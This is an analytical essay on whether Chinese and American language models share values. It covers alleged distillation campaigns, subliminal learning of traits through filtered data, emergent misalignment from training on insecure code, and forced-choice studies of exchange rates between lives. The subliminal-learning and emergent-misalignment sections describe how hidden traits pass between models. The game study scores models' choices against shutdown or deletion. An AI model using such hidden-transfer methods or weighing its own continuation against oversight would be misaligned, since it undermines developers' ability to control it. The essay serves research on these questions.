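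Even if every allegation were true, it would not explain why Qwen resembled American models in the 2025 study. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, but the agencies date Alibaba's alleged distillation to late 2025, and Anthropic's counts for Alibaba start in April 2026. Any values Qwen2.5 inherited must therefore have come from web text, public datasets or distillation that nobody has reported. The allegations are more relevant to recent versions of Qwen and Kimi, and they may not apply to every Chinese company. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

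### DeepSeek models built on Qwen

Chinese models also inherit from one another, in one case openly. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models built on other companies' pre-trained weights, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek then trained them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. One of the four Qwen-based models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has DeepSeek's name, but Alibaba pre-trained it.

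Three of the seven models that Chawla and colleagues test come from Alibaba's pre-training, and none come from DeepSeek's. The three are Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3.6 35B and a model labeled "DeepSeek-R1 14B". If they agreed about something, a reader counting developers in a chart would see two Chinese companies agreeing, although only one had supplied the starting weights.

The pair of 14B models is useful for a different reason. They share their pre-training but had different post-training, so differences between them show what post-training can change. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many separate rankings each model's choices seem to mix together:

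| Task | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 2.99 | 3.03 |
| Atomic half-lives | 4.08 | 4.48 |
| Jokes | 1.64 | 1.88 |
| Moral dilemmas | 4.89 | 2.81 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen models have similar counts on everything except the moral dilemmas. That would make sense if post-training affected moral choices more than factual ones, but there were technical problems in fitting two of the eight estimates, DeepSeek's for jokes and Qwen's for moral dilemmas. Models with similar counts can also rank items differently. On city populations, the DeepSeek model was inconsistent about Denver and Detroit, and Qwen about Louisville.

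### Whether coding and mathematics can carry values

The main objection to the idea that models inherit values through distillation is that the alleged campaigns mostly aimed to copy skills. A proof or a program doesn't show which people the model that wrote it would choose to save. Anthropic says the safeguards that prevent misuse of Claude do not transfer to distilled models. If a distilled model doesn't pick up Claude's refusals, it may not pick up Claude's other values either.

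The comparison with safeguards is weaker than it looks, though. Some of Anthropic's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, which no one could copy from Claude's answers. A company collecting useful answers would also throw away refusals, but it would keep thousands of ordinary answers that could reflect a preference for honesty or for saving lives.

Not all of the alleged data is technical. The US agencies list coaching, question answering and creative writing among the abilities that DeepSeek distilled, and customer service dialogue among Alibaba's. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges. It also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, as a reward model would. Of all the alleged practices, this is the most direct way for values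 to pass from one model to another, because the grader's judgments determine what the student model learns to do, although written criteria leave less room for Claude's own preferences.

The values in data distilled from a Western model depend partly on who writes the prompts. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's outputs to teach its model to do nearly the opposite of what Claude would do by default.

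Training on narrow technical data sometimes changes a model's values. In research on emergent misalignment, models trained to write code with undisclosed security flaws began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Training on careful, honest code might make a model more conscientious in general. But careful code by human programmers should do this too, so the model wouldn't be acquiring Claude's values in particular.

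### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5 7B.

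They also offered a mathematical explanation, which assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. In a simplified version, the teacher's trait comes from a small change d to those weights. Its outputs then shift by about Jd, where J is a matrix recording how sensitive each output is to each weight. One step of training the student to imitate the shifted outputs changes its weights by about ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of the student's change with the teacher's is

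d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. To a first approximation, the student can't move away from the trait, whatever the outputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the guarantee disappears.

Claude and Qwen do not share starting weights, which matters because Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still describes a shared base model as a condition for transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested a Chinese and an American model in both directions, using Qwen2.5 7B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B. After training on numbers generated by an OLMo model that preferred tigers, Qwen students named tigers in 2.6% of answers, down from 8.4%. With the roles reversed,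 the figure for OLMo fell from 11.3% to 6.2%. The results for cats and dogs showed no real transfer either.

Skills follow the same pattern. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3.6 35B to count letters, then had it answer the unrelated instructions in the Alpaca dataset. A second copy trained on those answers got better at counting letters, though it remained far below the first copy's 97.6% accuracy. Training on the answers did not improve a model from Nvidia's Nemotron family, which scored 9.8% before and 9.5% after.

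However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that hidden transfer can occur without the teacher and student sharing starting weights, pre-training text, size or architecture. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction, and the failures with Qwen, OLMo and Nemotron suggest that it shouldn't be expected from any given pair. The same paper cites work in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. This seems more relevant to Claude and Qwen than transfer through lists of numbers, because sentences can express an attitude in ways that a filter misses.

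Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect matters much outside the laboratory. They found it only with LoRA, a training method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. When they updated all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. In one setup, wolves appeared in 50.4% of a Qwen student's answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers left it out. Without any training, the rate was 8.9%. A large company post-training its main model would usually update all the weights, and its customers would use many different prompts.

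Values are therefore more likely to pass from American to Chinese models through the text's explicit content than through hidden signals. The same is probably true of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, because its teacher, R1, did not start from Qwen weights.

### How alike the outputs are

If models inherit a lot from common sources, they should also write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined this with models that included Qwen, Google's Gemma and those of the French company Mistral. In its best-known example, it reported that different models' answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" fell into two clusters.

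Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers do not form two clusters. They also objected that the original study used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline for judging how similar answers to the same prompt were. Any two metaphors about time will have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. Much of the reported similarity came from answering the same question. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

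Changing the prompt also reliably made the answers more varied, so some of the sameness is a default way of responding rather than a limit on what the models can write. Similar writing is also only indirect evidence of similar values, since two models could both compare time to a river and still disagree about the death penalty.

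## The view that forced choices do not reveal a value system

Independent convergence and inheritance are explanations of why models have similar values, so both depend on the assumption that forced choices measure values. Sceptics doubt that assumption. They accept that GPT-4o answers A-or-B questions in an orderly way, but question whether the answers predict what it would do elsewhere, or even what it would choose if the question changed slightly.

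### What an exchange rate between lives means

Much of the dispute concerns GPT-4o's exchange rates between human lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued roughly ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, and that it valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. In another experiment, it valued about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist life. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, but argue that its choices expose biases that direct questions miss.

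One critic objected to the claim that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" lives at these rates. Most people would take this as a prediction about behavior. They might expect GPT-4o to advise an army to sacrifice several Americans to save one Japanese person, or to give Japanese lives extra weight when comparing charities. Researchers could test such predictions by simulating these situations and varying the nationalities. The critic thinks curves fitted to one-letter answers provide very little evidence about what GPT-4o would do in either situation.

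Mazeika replied that forced choices are common in behavioral economics, that the curves fit well, and that preferences about hypothetical situations are worth studying even if behavior differs. If somebody says they hate people from a certain country, that is worrying whether or not they would hurt them. This is a good reason to study the answers, but it doesn't support the stronger claim about what GPT-4o would trade.

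### The same question with the cost spelled out

Another critic reran the experiment with the released code and a reworded prompt. In the original prompt, the model might have to choose between a world in which 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and one in which 500 Muslims are, with no mention of what happens to the other group. The new version added that the 500 Muslims die in the first option and the 600 Christians die in the second. If GPT-4o had already understood the question as a choice between the two groups, the added words should have made little difference.

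| Value GPT-4o places on one life | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives with the original wording, somewhat below the published figure, and about 1.7 with the new wording. The order of the groups stayed the same, so the rewording mainly affected the size of the differences.

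Exchange rates are especially sensitive to such changes because they depend exponentially on differences in utility. If two goods have the same slope a and their intercepts are b₁ and b₂, one unit of the first equals

N = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a)

units of the second. The rate can fall because the model cares less about nationality, which shrinks the gap between the intercepts, or because it cares more about the number of lives, which raises the slope. The rates alone don't show which of these happened. An American and a Chinese model could also rank countries identically and still have very different exchange rates, if one of them responded to the prompt as a choice between groups and the other as a question about news.

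Mazeika said that the prompt was meant to compare the states of the world that two pieces of news imply, so adding deaths to the options changes the worlds being compared and could reasonably change the utilities. The critic answered that the phrase "value of lives" is then misleading. News that an American has recovered from malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and might mean an outbreak. The same news from Nigeria implies nothing unusual, so someone could prefer to hear it without valuing Nigerians more.

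Mazeika pointed out that the experiment asked about terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, and argued that the words "who would otherwise die" made clear that only one group could be saved. The critic thought this contradicted the earlier reply, and said the released code seemed to produce the published chart from a version without those words. The two did not resolve the disagreement. Mazeika is probably right that malaria exaggerates the problem, but that doesn't explain why stating the deaths explicitly made the differences so much smaller.

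### Reasoning before answering

Mazeika agreed that a model does not have a single utility function, and said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. Mazeika compared this to the difference between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking in people. On that view, the quick answers still express values, but a description of a model's values is incomplete unless it includes how much the model reasoned.

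The 2025 comparison used one-letter answers without written reasoning, so its results on utility convergence may not hold when models reason before answering. Models that agree in their quick answers might disagree after reasoning. They might also agree more, if reasoning moved all their exchange rates towards 1.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the effect of reasoning on models' ratings depends heavily on which cultural value is being compared. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to express opposite cultural values, then asked five models to compare the letters, with or without explaining their reasoning first. Explaining first had a large effect on ratings of letters that contrasted long-term and short-term thinking (0.77 on the study's measure) but almost no effect on ratings of letters that contrasted attitudes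 to hierarchy (0.015).

### How far the answers survive a change of wording or setting

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affect the utilities. Besides translating the questions into other languages, they changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They also asked which option the model would "select" instead of which it preferred, relabeled A and B as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and put the questions after long passages of software-engineering work. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions, but the paper again shows results only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, not Qwen.

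These checks are compatible with the critic's result because they changed the question but not the descriptions of the outcomes, which the critic changed. The correlations also cover outcomes as different as kayaks and asteroid strikes, so they can stay high even if preferences between similar outcomes change.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares how models, including Qwen, rank 50 outcomes in different deployment contexts, the settings in which people use a model. The outcomes fall into six domains, including money and the model's own shutdown or replacement. Qwen's rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.82 across the domains, but was 1.00 in one and 0.42 in another. A high correlation may not mean much in an easy domain, since almost any model would choose $1 million over $100. Context also changed how models ranked countries, so the stable order in the critic's rerun may not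 hold more generally.

Language can matter more than the checks on GPT-4o suggest. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in English and one other language. Changing the language moved the probability of a choice by about 20 percentage points on average and flipped the choice in two to six dilemmas. But Claude Opus gave less extreme answers than Claude Haiku in both languages. If this is typical, researchers could still compare models even though each model's answers depend on the language. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one company's models.

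Khan and colleagues found a similar problem with survey questions. They gave five Western models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and varied whether the answer scale ran up or down and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. If researchers tested a Chinese and an American model in different formats, the format alone could therefore produce a difference between them. Using the same format for both removes only part of this problem, because the two models could still react differently to it.

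### Indifference and the missing neutral answer

Forced choices also make it hard to tell a weak preference from no preference. On close calls, GPT-4o tends to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's tendency as indifference. Such tendencies become rarer in larger models.

Utilities fit better after averaging over both orders, which suggests that these are close calls, but a model that always answers "A" may still prefer one outcome. If the Thurstonian formula gives an outcome a lead of 0.5 standard deviations, the model should choose it in 69% of answers. But if being listed first adds another 2 standard deviations to an option's lead, the model will choose that outcome in 99% of answers when it comes first and in 7% when it comes second. The average is 53%, which makes the model look almost indifferent despite its preference.

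*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* raises the same difficulty about Claude Opus, which split almost evenly on questions of taste, such as which of two melodies it preferred. It could have been indifferent, or it could have kept choosing the option in the same position. Averaging over the two orders stops position from favoring either option but hides how strongly position affected the choices. Two models with the same preferences can then seem to differ in how strongly they hold them. Comparisons between developers should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

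Khan and colleagues took a more direct approach by offering GPT-4o a neutral answer. They asked it about every pair of the 11 countries in the original exchange-rate experiment. With a four-point scale that had no midpoint, it favored some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. With a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues concluded that the format had largely produced the apparent preferences.

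Khan and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that GPT-4o is indifferent when it has to choose. An indifferent model should split its answers evenly between countries, and GPT-4o did not. It may have learned in post-training to say that all lives are equal, in which case offering it a neutral option is much like asking it outright whether they are. The researchers also gave each country a score instead of measuring exchange rates, so we don't know whether GPT-4o would stay neutral between one Japanese life and five American ones.

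A sceptic can reply that treating people equally whenever possible is also a value, and that it matters more in practice because a chatbot can usually decline to choose between nationalities. The forced answers would matter more if GPT-4o were allocating scarce medicine and had to choose who received it.

Models from different developers also differ widely in how often they give neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked to state their preferences. The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "depends". In scenarios designed to reveal preferences indirectly, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still mostly took a side, while Mistral's 8B models were neutral almost every time. Forced choices conceal these differences, so two models could have the same fitted utilities even if one states preferences when neutral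 answers are allowed and the other declines to rank the options.

### Whether models act on their utilities

When critics objected that choosing "A" or "B" is not an action, Mazeika answered that a language model acts by producing text. That is true, but not all text has consequences. When GPT-4o says which painting it would save from a fire, for example, no real painting is at risk. Two studies tried to give models more of a stake in their answers.

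In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game in which a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and scores that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 earns free time. They varied the size of the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and ran the game 50 times at each level. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in all six versions, which gave 48 combinations of model and version. They did not test any Chinese models.

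Only five combinations, or 10.4%, showed coherent preferences. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up the extra points once the chance of deletion reached 50%. The paper's introduction gives the share of coherent combinations as 8.3%, which matches the four cases with a sharp switch but omits the one with a gradual change. Another 26 combinations showed no trade-off.

These numbers probably make the models look less coherent than they are. The prompt's stated goal is to maximize points, so a model that always picks 3 may simply be following instructions. The criteria are also strict. Of the 17 combinations rated weak, 12 had effects large enough for the top category but missed it because the change was neither smooth nor a clean switch. GPT-4o's choices varied by 90 percentage points depending on how severely the game would restrict its abilities, yet still counted as weak. A random utility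 model would allow some irregularity of this kind.

The other study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tests whether a model works harder for outcomes it seems to prefer. Researchers gave models pairs of prompts that set the same task but promised different outcomes for doing it well, one from the top third of the model's utilities and one from the bottom third. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcome had been promised. Across 8,400 pairs of prompts, the study reports a gap between utilities and behavior, even though all 28 sets of utilities had passed its test of fit. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against treating fitted utilities as motives. A model may not expect anyone to keep the promise, or may already be doing its best.

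### One ranking or several

Even if forced choices do measure preferences, it may be wrong to summarize them with one ranking per model. Chawla and colleagues tested this on their seven models and four tasks, using a property called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model might choose A over B in 70% of answers and B over C in 80%. If one ranking explains its choices and all the options are equally noisy, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, because A and C are further apart than either of the other pairs. If it chooses A over C only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points.

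Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all sets of three items. Some would occur by chance, so they fitted a single-ranking model without assuming a particular curve and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it for comparison. With the wording and order held fixed, the real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for every language model on every task.

This counts against Bradley–Terry, but less clearly against the Thurstonian model in the 2025 study, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If A, B and C have means of 1.2, 1 and 0, and variances of 4, 0.25 and 0.25, the model predicts that A beats B 54% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 72% of the time. The 20-point shortfall between the last two figures comes from A's greater noise, even though the three outcomes have a single ranking. Unequal noise still can't explain full cycles, such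 as gpt-oss-20b's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such cycles arise in the same way as a paradox of voting. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, each voter is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A language model might likewise switch between several consistent rankings. In their mixture model, the probability of choosing i over j is

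P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) e^θᵢₖ / (e^θᵢₖ + e^θⱼₖ)]

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of option i in that ranking, and αₖ is how often the model chooses at random while using it. The fit allows up to five rankings. Chawla and colleagues summarize the weights πₖ as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 1 if the model always uses the same ranking and 2 if it uses two equally often. People's answers to the moral dilemmas split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or about 2.6 effective rankings.

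| Source of the answers | Effective rankings on moral dilemmas |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 3.86 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 2.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.81 |
| People | 2.57 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Allen Institute) | 2.43 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 1.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 1.00 |

The three Chinese models, all built on models Alibaba pre-trained, have fairly high numbers, but so does OpenAI's. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 14B is 4.89, almost the maximum of five. In simulations, the method was reliable with up to four rankings and less so with five, so this figure is better evidence that one ranking fits badly than that the model has five distinct moral outlooks.

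A high effective number of rankings can also mean confusion. OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 effective rankings of cities by population, which is a matter of fact. The case for several sets of values is stronger for Qwen3.6 35B, which had about one ranking for jokes (1.00) and city populations (1.11) but nearly three for moral dilemmas. Switching between rankings can't be the only cause of inconsistent choices, because Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking in its moral choices under the mixture model but a larger excess shortfall than gpt-oss-20b.

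The mixture's advantage in predicting choices between new pairs was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, so the extra rankings are unlikely to be just fitting noise. A defender of the 2025 results could still point out that all seven models are fairly small and that Gemma 4, one of the two largest, has a single moral ranking, but the slightly larger Qwen3.6 has more than one.

### What an averaged ranking hides

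If models do switch between rankings, comparing their averages can hide both disagreement and agreement. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 35B and gpt-oss-20b have similar averaged rankings of whom to sacrifice, although some of their component rankings disagree. They also found agreement between some component rankings of DeepSeek-R1 14B and gpt-oss-20b, whose averaged rankings are dissimilar.

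Averages can hide disagreement among a model's answers. Suppose one model always uses a ranking that favors sparing the vulnerable, while another uses that ranking in 70% of its answers and the opposite ranking in the other 30%. If each answer has a 90% chance of following the ranking in use, the first model spares a child over an adult in 90% of answers and the second in 66%. Their averaged rankings are identical, but a single answer from the second model has a 30% chance of being based on the opposite ranking.

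Averages can also hide agreement. If both models use those two rankings, but one uses the first ranking 60% of the time and the other uses it 40% of the time, the first model spares the child in 58% of answers and the second model in 42%. Their averaged rankings are opposites, even though the models differ only in how often they use each ranking.

Two models from one company can also differ greatly. The averaged moral rankings of Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of only 0.06. Gemma 4 spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, much as the most common human ranking does. Neither of Gemma 3's two main rankings is as easy to interpret.

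Models trained on the same text could plausibly learn the same set of rankings, and post-training could then change how often they use each one. Two developers' models might therefore differ widely in their average choices despite having learned much the same rankings. Chawla and colleagues did not test this, and they say their inferred rankings still need independent confirmation, for example from the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

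## Whether Chinese models fall inside the same cluster

A cluster is a group of models whose answers differ less from one another than from those of models outside the group. If forced choices measure something reasonably stable, they can show whether Chinese models fall in the same cluster as American ones. The 2025 study could test this only for Alibaba's Qwen. Later studies added DeepSeek and Kimi, but most of them cover only one kind of outcome, such as which patients to save, which country should gain influence, or which conversation was more pleasant. A Chinese model could agree with American models about patients but disagree with them about countries.

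### Four groups of models

Most of the evidence about DeepSeek and Kimi comes from a pseudonymous blogger, Arctotherium (2025), who reran Mazeika and colleagues' exchange-rate experiment in October 2025 because the models in the original study were out of date. Each model had to choose between saving different numbers of people from terminal illness, and the people differed in race, sex, religion or immigration status. Arctotherium sorted the models into roughly four sets:

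| Models | What they have in common |
|---|---|
| Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Noticeable differences between all the groups in each category; closest to GPT-4o |
| GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 | Fairly equal values, except for much lower ones for the least favored groups, such as white people, men and immigration officers |
| GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano | Strong preferences in every category, different from GPT-5's |
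| Grok 4 Fast | Nearly equal values across race and sex |

All three Chinese models are in the same cluster as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Arctotherium seems to have grouped the models by judgment, not with a clustering algorithm, so the boundaries between clusters are imprecise. DeepSeek V3.2 is an update of V3.1, so one would expect the two to agree. Kimi K2 is the only Moonshot model in the comparison.

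Arctotherium interprets the results politically, calling the Claude models "extremely woke" and suggesting that xAI made Grok 4 Fast egalitarian on purpose, since its answers resemble Elon Musk's views. Arctotherium also doubts that the other companies intended their models' exchange rates or would endorse them. The measured rates are not enough to confirm or rule out any of these interpretations. A rate of one to one, for example, could come from a deliberate policy about race, or from training that happened to make the model less sensitive to how a prompt describes people.

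### Race and sex

DeepSeek V3.1 looks most like the American models on race, where Arctotherium found it almost indistinguishable from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5 values all the non-white groups about equally, but a white life at about a twentieth of a non-white one. *Are AI models racist?*, Statement's news article about the experiment, gives figures for Grok 4 Fast that are all close to one.

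| Model | White life, in Black lives | White life, in South Asian lives | South Asian life, in Black lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | about 0.05 | about 0.05 | about 1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 |

The number of clusters depends on which groups are compared. Both Claude models and GPT-5 value a white life at between a seventeenth and a twentieth of a South Asian one. DeepSeek V3.1 clusters with them on this comparison, and only Grok 4 Fast is far away. The Claude models differ from GPT-5 mainly in how they rank the non-white groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 values one South Asian life at 2.2 Black lives, while GPT-5 values the two roughly equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 is closer to GPT-5 than to Sonnet on this ratio.

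The models agreed more about sex, and all of them preferred saving women to saving men, even Grok 4 Fast. DeepSeek V3.1 put non-binary people first, then women, then men. GPT-5 had the same order, with only a small preference for non-binary people. The American models varied a good deal in how strongly they preferred women to men. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a woman at about 1.5 men, and GPT-5 Mini at 4.35.

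### Immigrants and native-born Americans

DeepSeek V3.1 was the only model that valued native-born Americans above immigrants. It valued a native-born American 4.33 times as much as a skilled immigrant and 6.5 times as much as an immigrant with no further description. Setting the value of a native-born American to 1 makes DeepSeek easier to compare with two American models. The Claude values are approximate because they come from dividing Arctotherium's rounded ratios.

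| Value of one life (native-born American = 1) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant, no kind specified | about 13 | 2 to 3 | 0.15 |
| Skilled immigrant | about 6 | 2 to 3 | 0.23 |

Exchange rates are ratios, so it is natural to measure the distance between two models by dividing one rate by the other. For immigrants whose type isn't specified, Claude Haiku's rate is about five times GPT-5's, and GPT-5's is about 16 times DeepSeek V3.1's. DeepSeek V3.1 is therefore much farther from GPT-5 on this question than Claude Haiku is, even though Arctotherium's overall grouping puts DeepSeek with GPT-5 and Claude in a different group.

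The order of the groups differs less between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 than the rates do. Both models rank "illegal aliens" and agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, well below everyone else. The main difference is that DeepSeek ranks native-born Americans above the other immigrants, while GPT-5 ranks them below.

It is too early to call this preference for citizens over immigrants a Chinese view of immigration. If Arctotherium asked DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 the same questions, neither shared the preference, which would make it specific to one version of one model. Such a preference is also hardly unique to China. The categories are American, and nobody asked these models about migrants to China.

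The results also suggest that the name a prompt gives a group can matter more than who belongs to it. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to largely the same people. GPT-5 valued a legal immigrant at about 33 ICE agents and an undocumented immigrant roughly as highly, but an illegal alien at about three, so the choice of name changed the value about elevenfold. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the change was more than fortyfold. Undocumented immigrants were its most valued group, each worth over 40 native-born Americans, and illegal aliens were its second least valued. Both effects are larger than DeepSeek V3.1's 6.5-fold preference for native-born Americans over immigrants.

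A likely explanation is that models respond to the tone of a phrase, which they could have learned from how people use it in pre-training text or from the ratings in post-training. This would affect the results on race too. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-5 might give similar answers because "white" has similar associations for both in this kind of sentence, even if they don't agree on how much a white patient's life is worth. Researchers could test this by describing each group in several ways, for example as Americans with German ancestry instead of white people, and averaging the results. DeepSeek's departure on immigration would be more convincing if it remained after researchers replaced "native-born Americans" with "people who were born in the United States".

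### Religion and politics

On religion, DeepSeek V3.1 is close to the American models except in how it values atheists. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the groups, from most to least valued, as Jewish, Muslim, atheist, Hindu, Buddhist and Christian, with much smaller ratios between groups than for race or immigration. DeepSeek V3.1 also valued Jews and Muslims more and Christians and Buddhists less, but unlike GPT-4o, it put atheists among the less valued groups.

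This is a fairly small change to a ranking of six groups. If DeepSeek ranked the other five groups in the same order as Gemini, and atheists only swapped places with Hindus, the rank correlation between the two models would be 0.94. If atheists dropped from third place to last, the correlation would still be 0.66.

The exception also doesn't fit the most obvious political explanation. China's ruling party is officially atheist, so a model that had absorbed its outlook should presumably value atheists more. Statement concludes that DeepSeek will favor everyone except white people and Christians, but DeepSeek also gave low values to atheists and Buddhists. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's high value for native-born Americans, many of whom are white and Christian.

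Arctotherium later applied the method to sexual orientation, political affiliation, and Israelis and Palestinians. According to the published summary of the political results, most models valued environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, and Claude strongly preferred communists. The summary does not single out any Chinese model. It would be interesting to test whether DeepSeek and Kimi also favor communists, given that Claude, an American model, does.

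### Countries, companies and people

American models do not favor their own country by default. GPT-4o valued one Nigerian life as much as roughly 20 American lives, and of 11 nationalities it ranked Chinese people fifth and Americans last. A Chinese model that valued Chinese lives above American ones would therefore agree with GPT-4o on that comparison, even though one might expect Chinese and American models to disagree most about China and the United States.

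Preferring to save people from a country is different from wanting its government to have more power. The Center for AI Safety's AI Values Dashboard compares DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 on questions about influence and trust. The questions about people ask which of two people the model would rather work for and support, whose growing influence it would welcome more, whom it trusts more to do the right thing, and whom it cares about more. The questions about companies are similar, but none asks about caring. The questions about countries ask only which country's growing influence the model would welcome more and which country it trusts more to be a force for good.

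The Center for AI Safety reports clear differences in whom AI systems favor, trust and want to see succeed. This could mean that the models differ from one another, or that the models favor some people, companies and countries over others. Only the first reading is relevant to whether DeepSeek belongs with the other models.

The dashboard's questions contain no quantities, so its scores show how reliably a model picks one country over another but give no exchange rates. The models also answer with extended reasoning switched off, so they may show stronger preferences than they would with it on, as happened with exchange rates between lives.

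A model directly compares China and the United States in at most four answers, because there are two questions about countries and it answers each once per order. Its overall ranking is based on more evidence, because it also compares every country with all the others. If the list had 50 countries, for example, each would appear in 196 comparisons (49 other countries, two questions and two orders).

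Refusals are a bigger problem for a Chinese model. The dashboard drops them, which is harmless if they are rare or unrelated to the answer the model would have given. In *Cross-National Audit*, which used political questions about many countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of prompts and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The refusal rate on the dashboard's milder questions could be much lower. But if DeepSeek refuses mainly when an honest answer would be unfavorable to China, dropping the refusals will raise China's score.

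The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Say a model would choose China in 50 of 100 comparisons with equally favored countries, but refuses to answer in half of the 50 cases where it would choose the other country. The record then shows 50 wins and 25 losses. Those are odds of two to one, and the Elo scale turns them into a lead of

400 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 120 points

over countries that the model likes just as much. The dashboard's downloadable data makes such cases hard to spot at a glance, because it uses the label "tie" both for a refusal and for a choice that flips with the order of the options. Anyone comparing DeepSeek with GPT-5.5 on China should first count how often each refused.

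Answers about trust also depend on beliefs, so two models with the same values could disagree about China because they learned different accounts of its history. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because only one of the four models is Chinese. If one model is an outlier for reasons unrelated to its country of origin, there is a one-in-four chance that it is the Chinese one.

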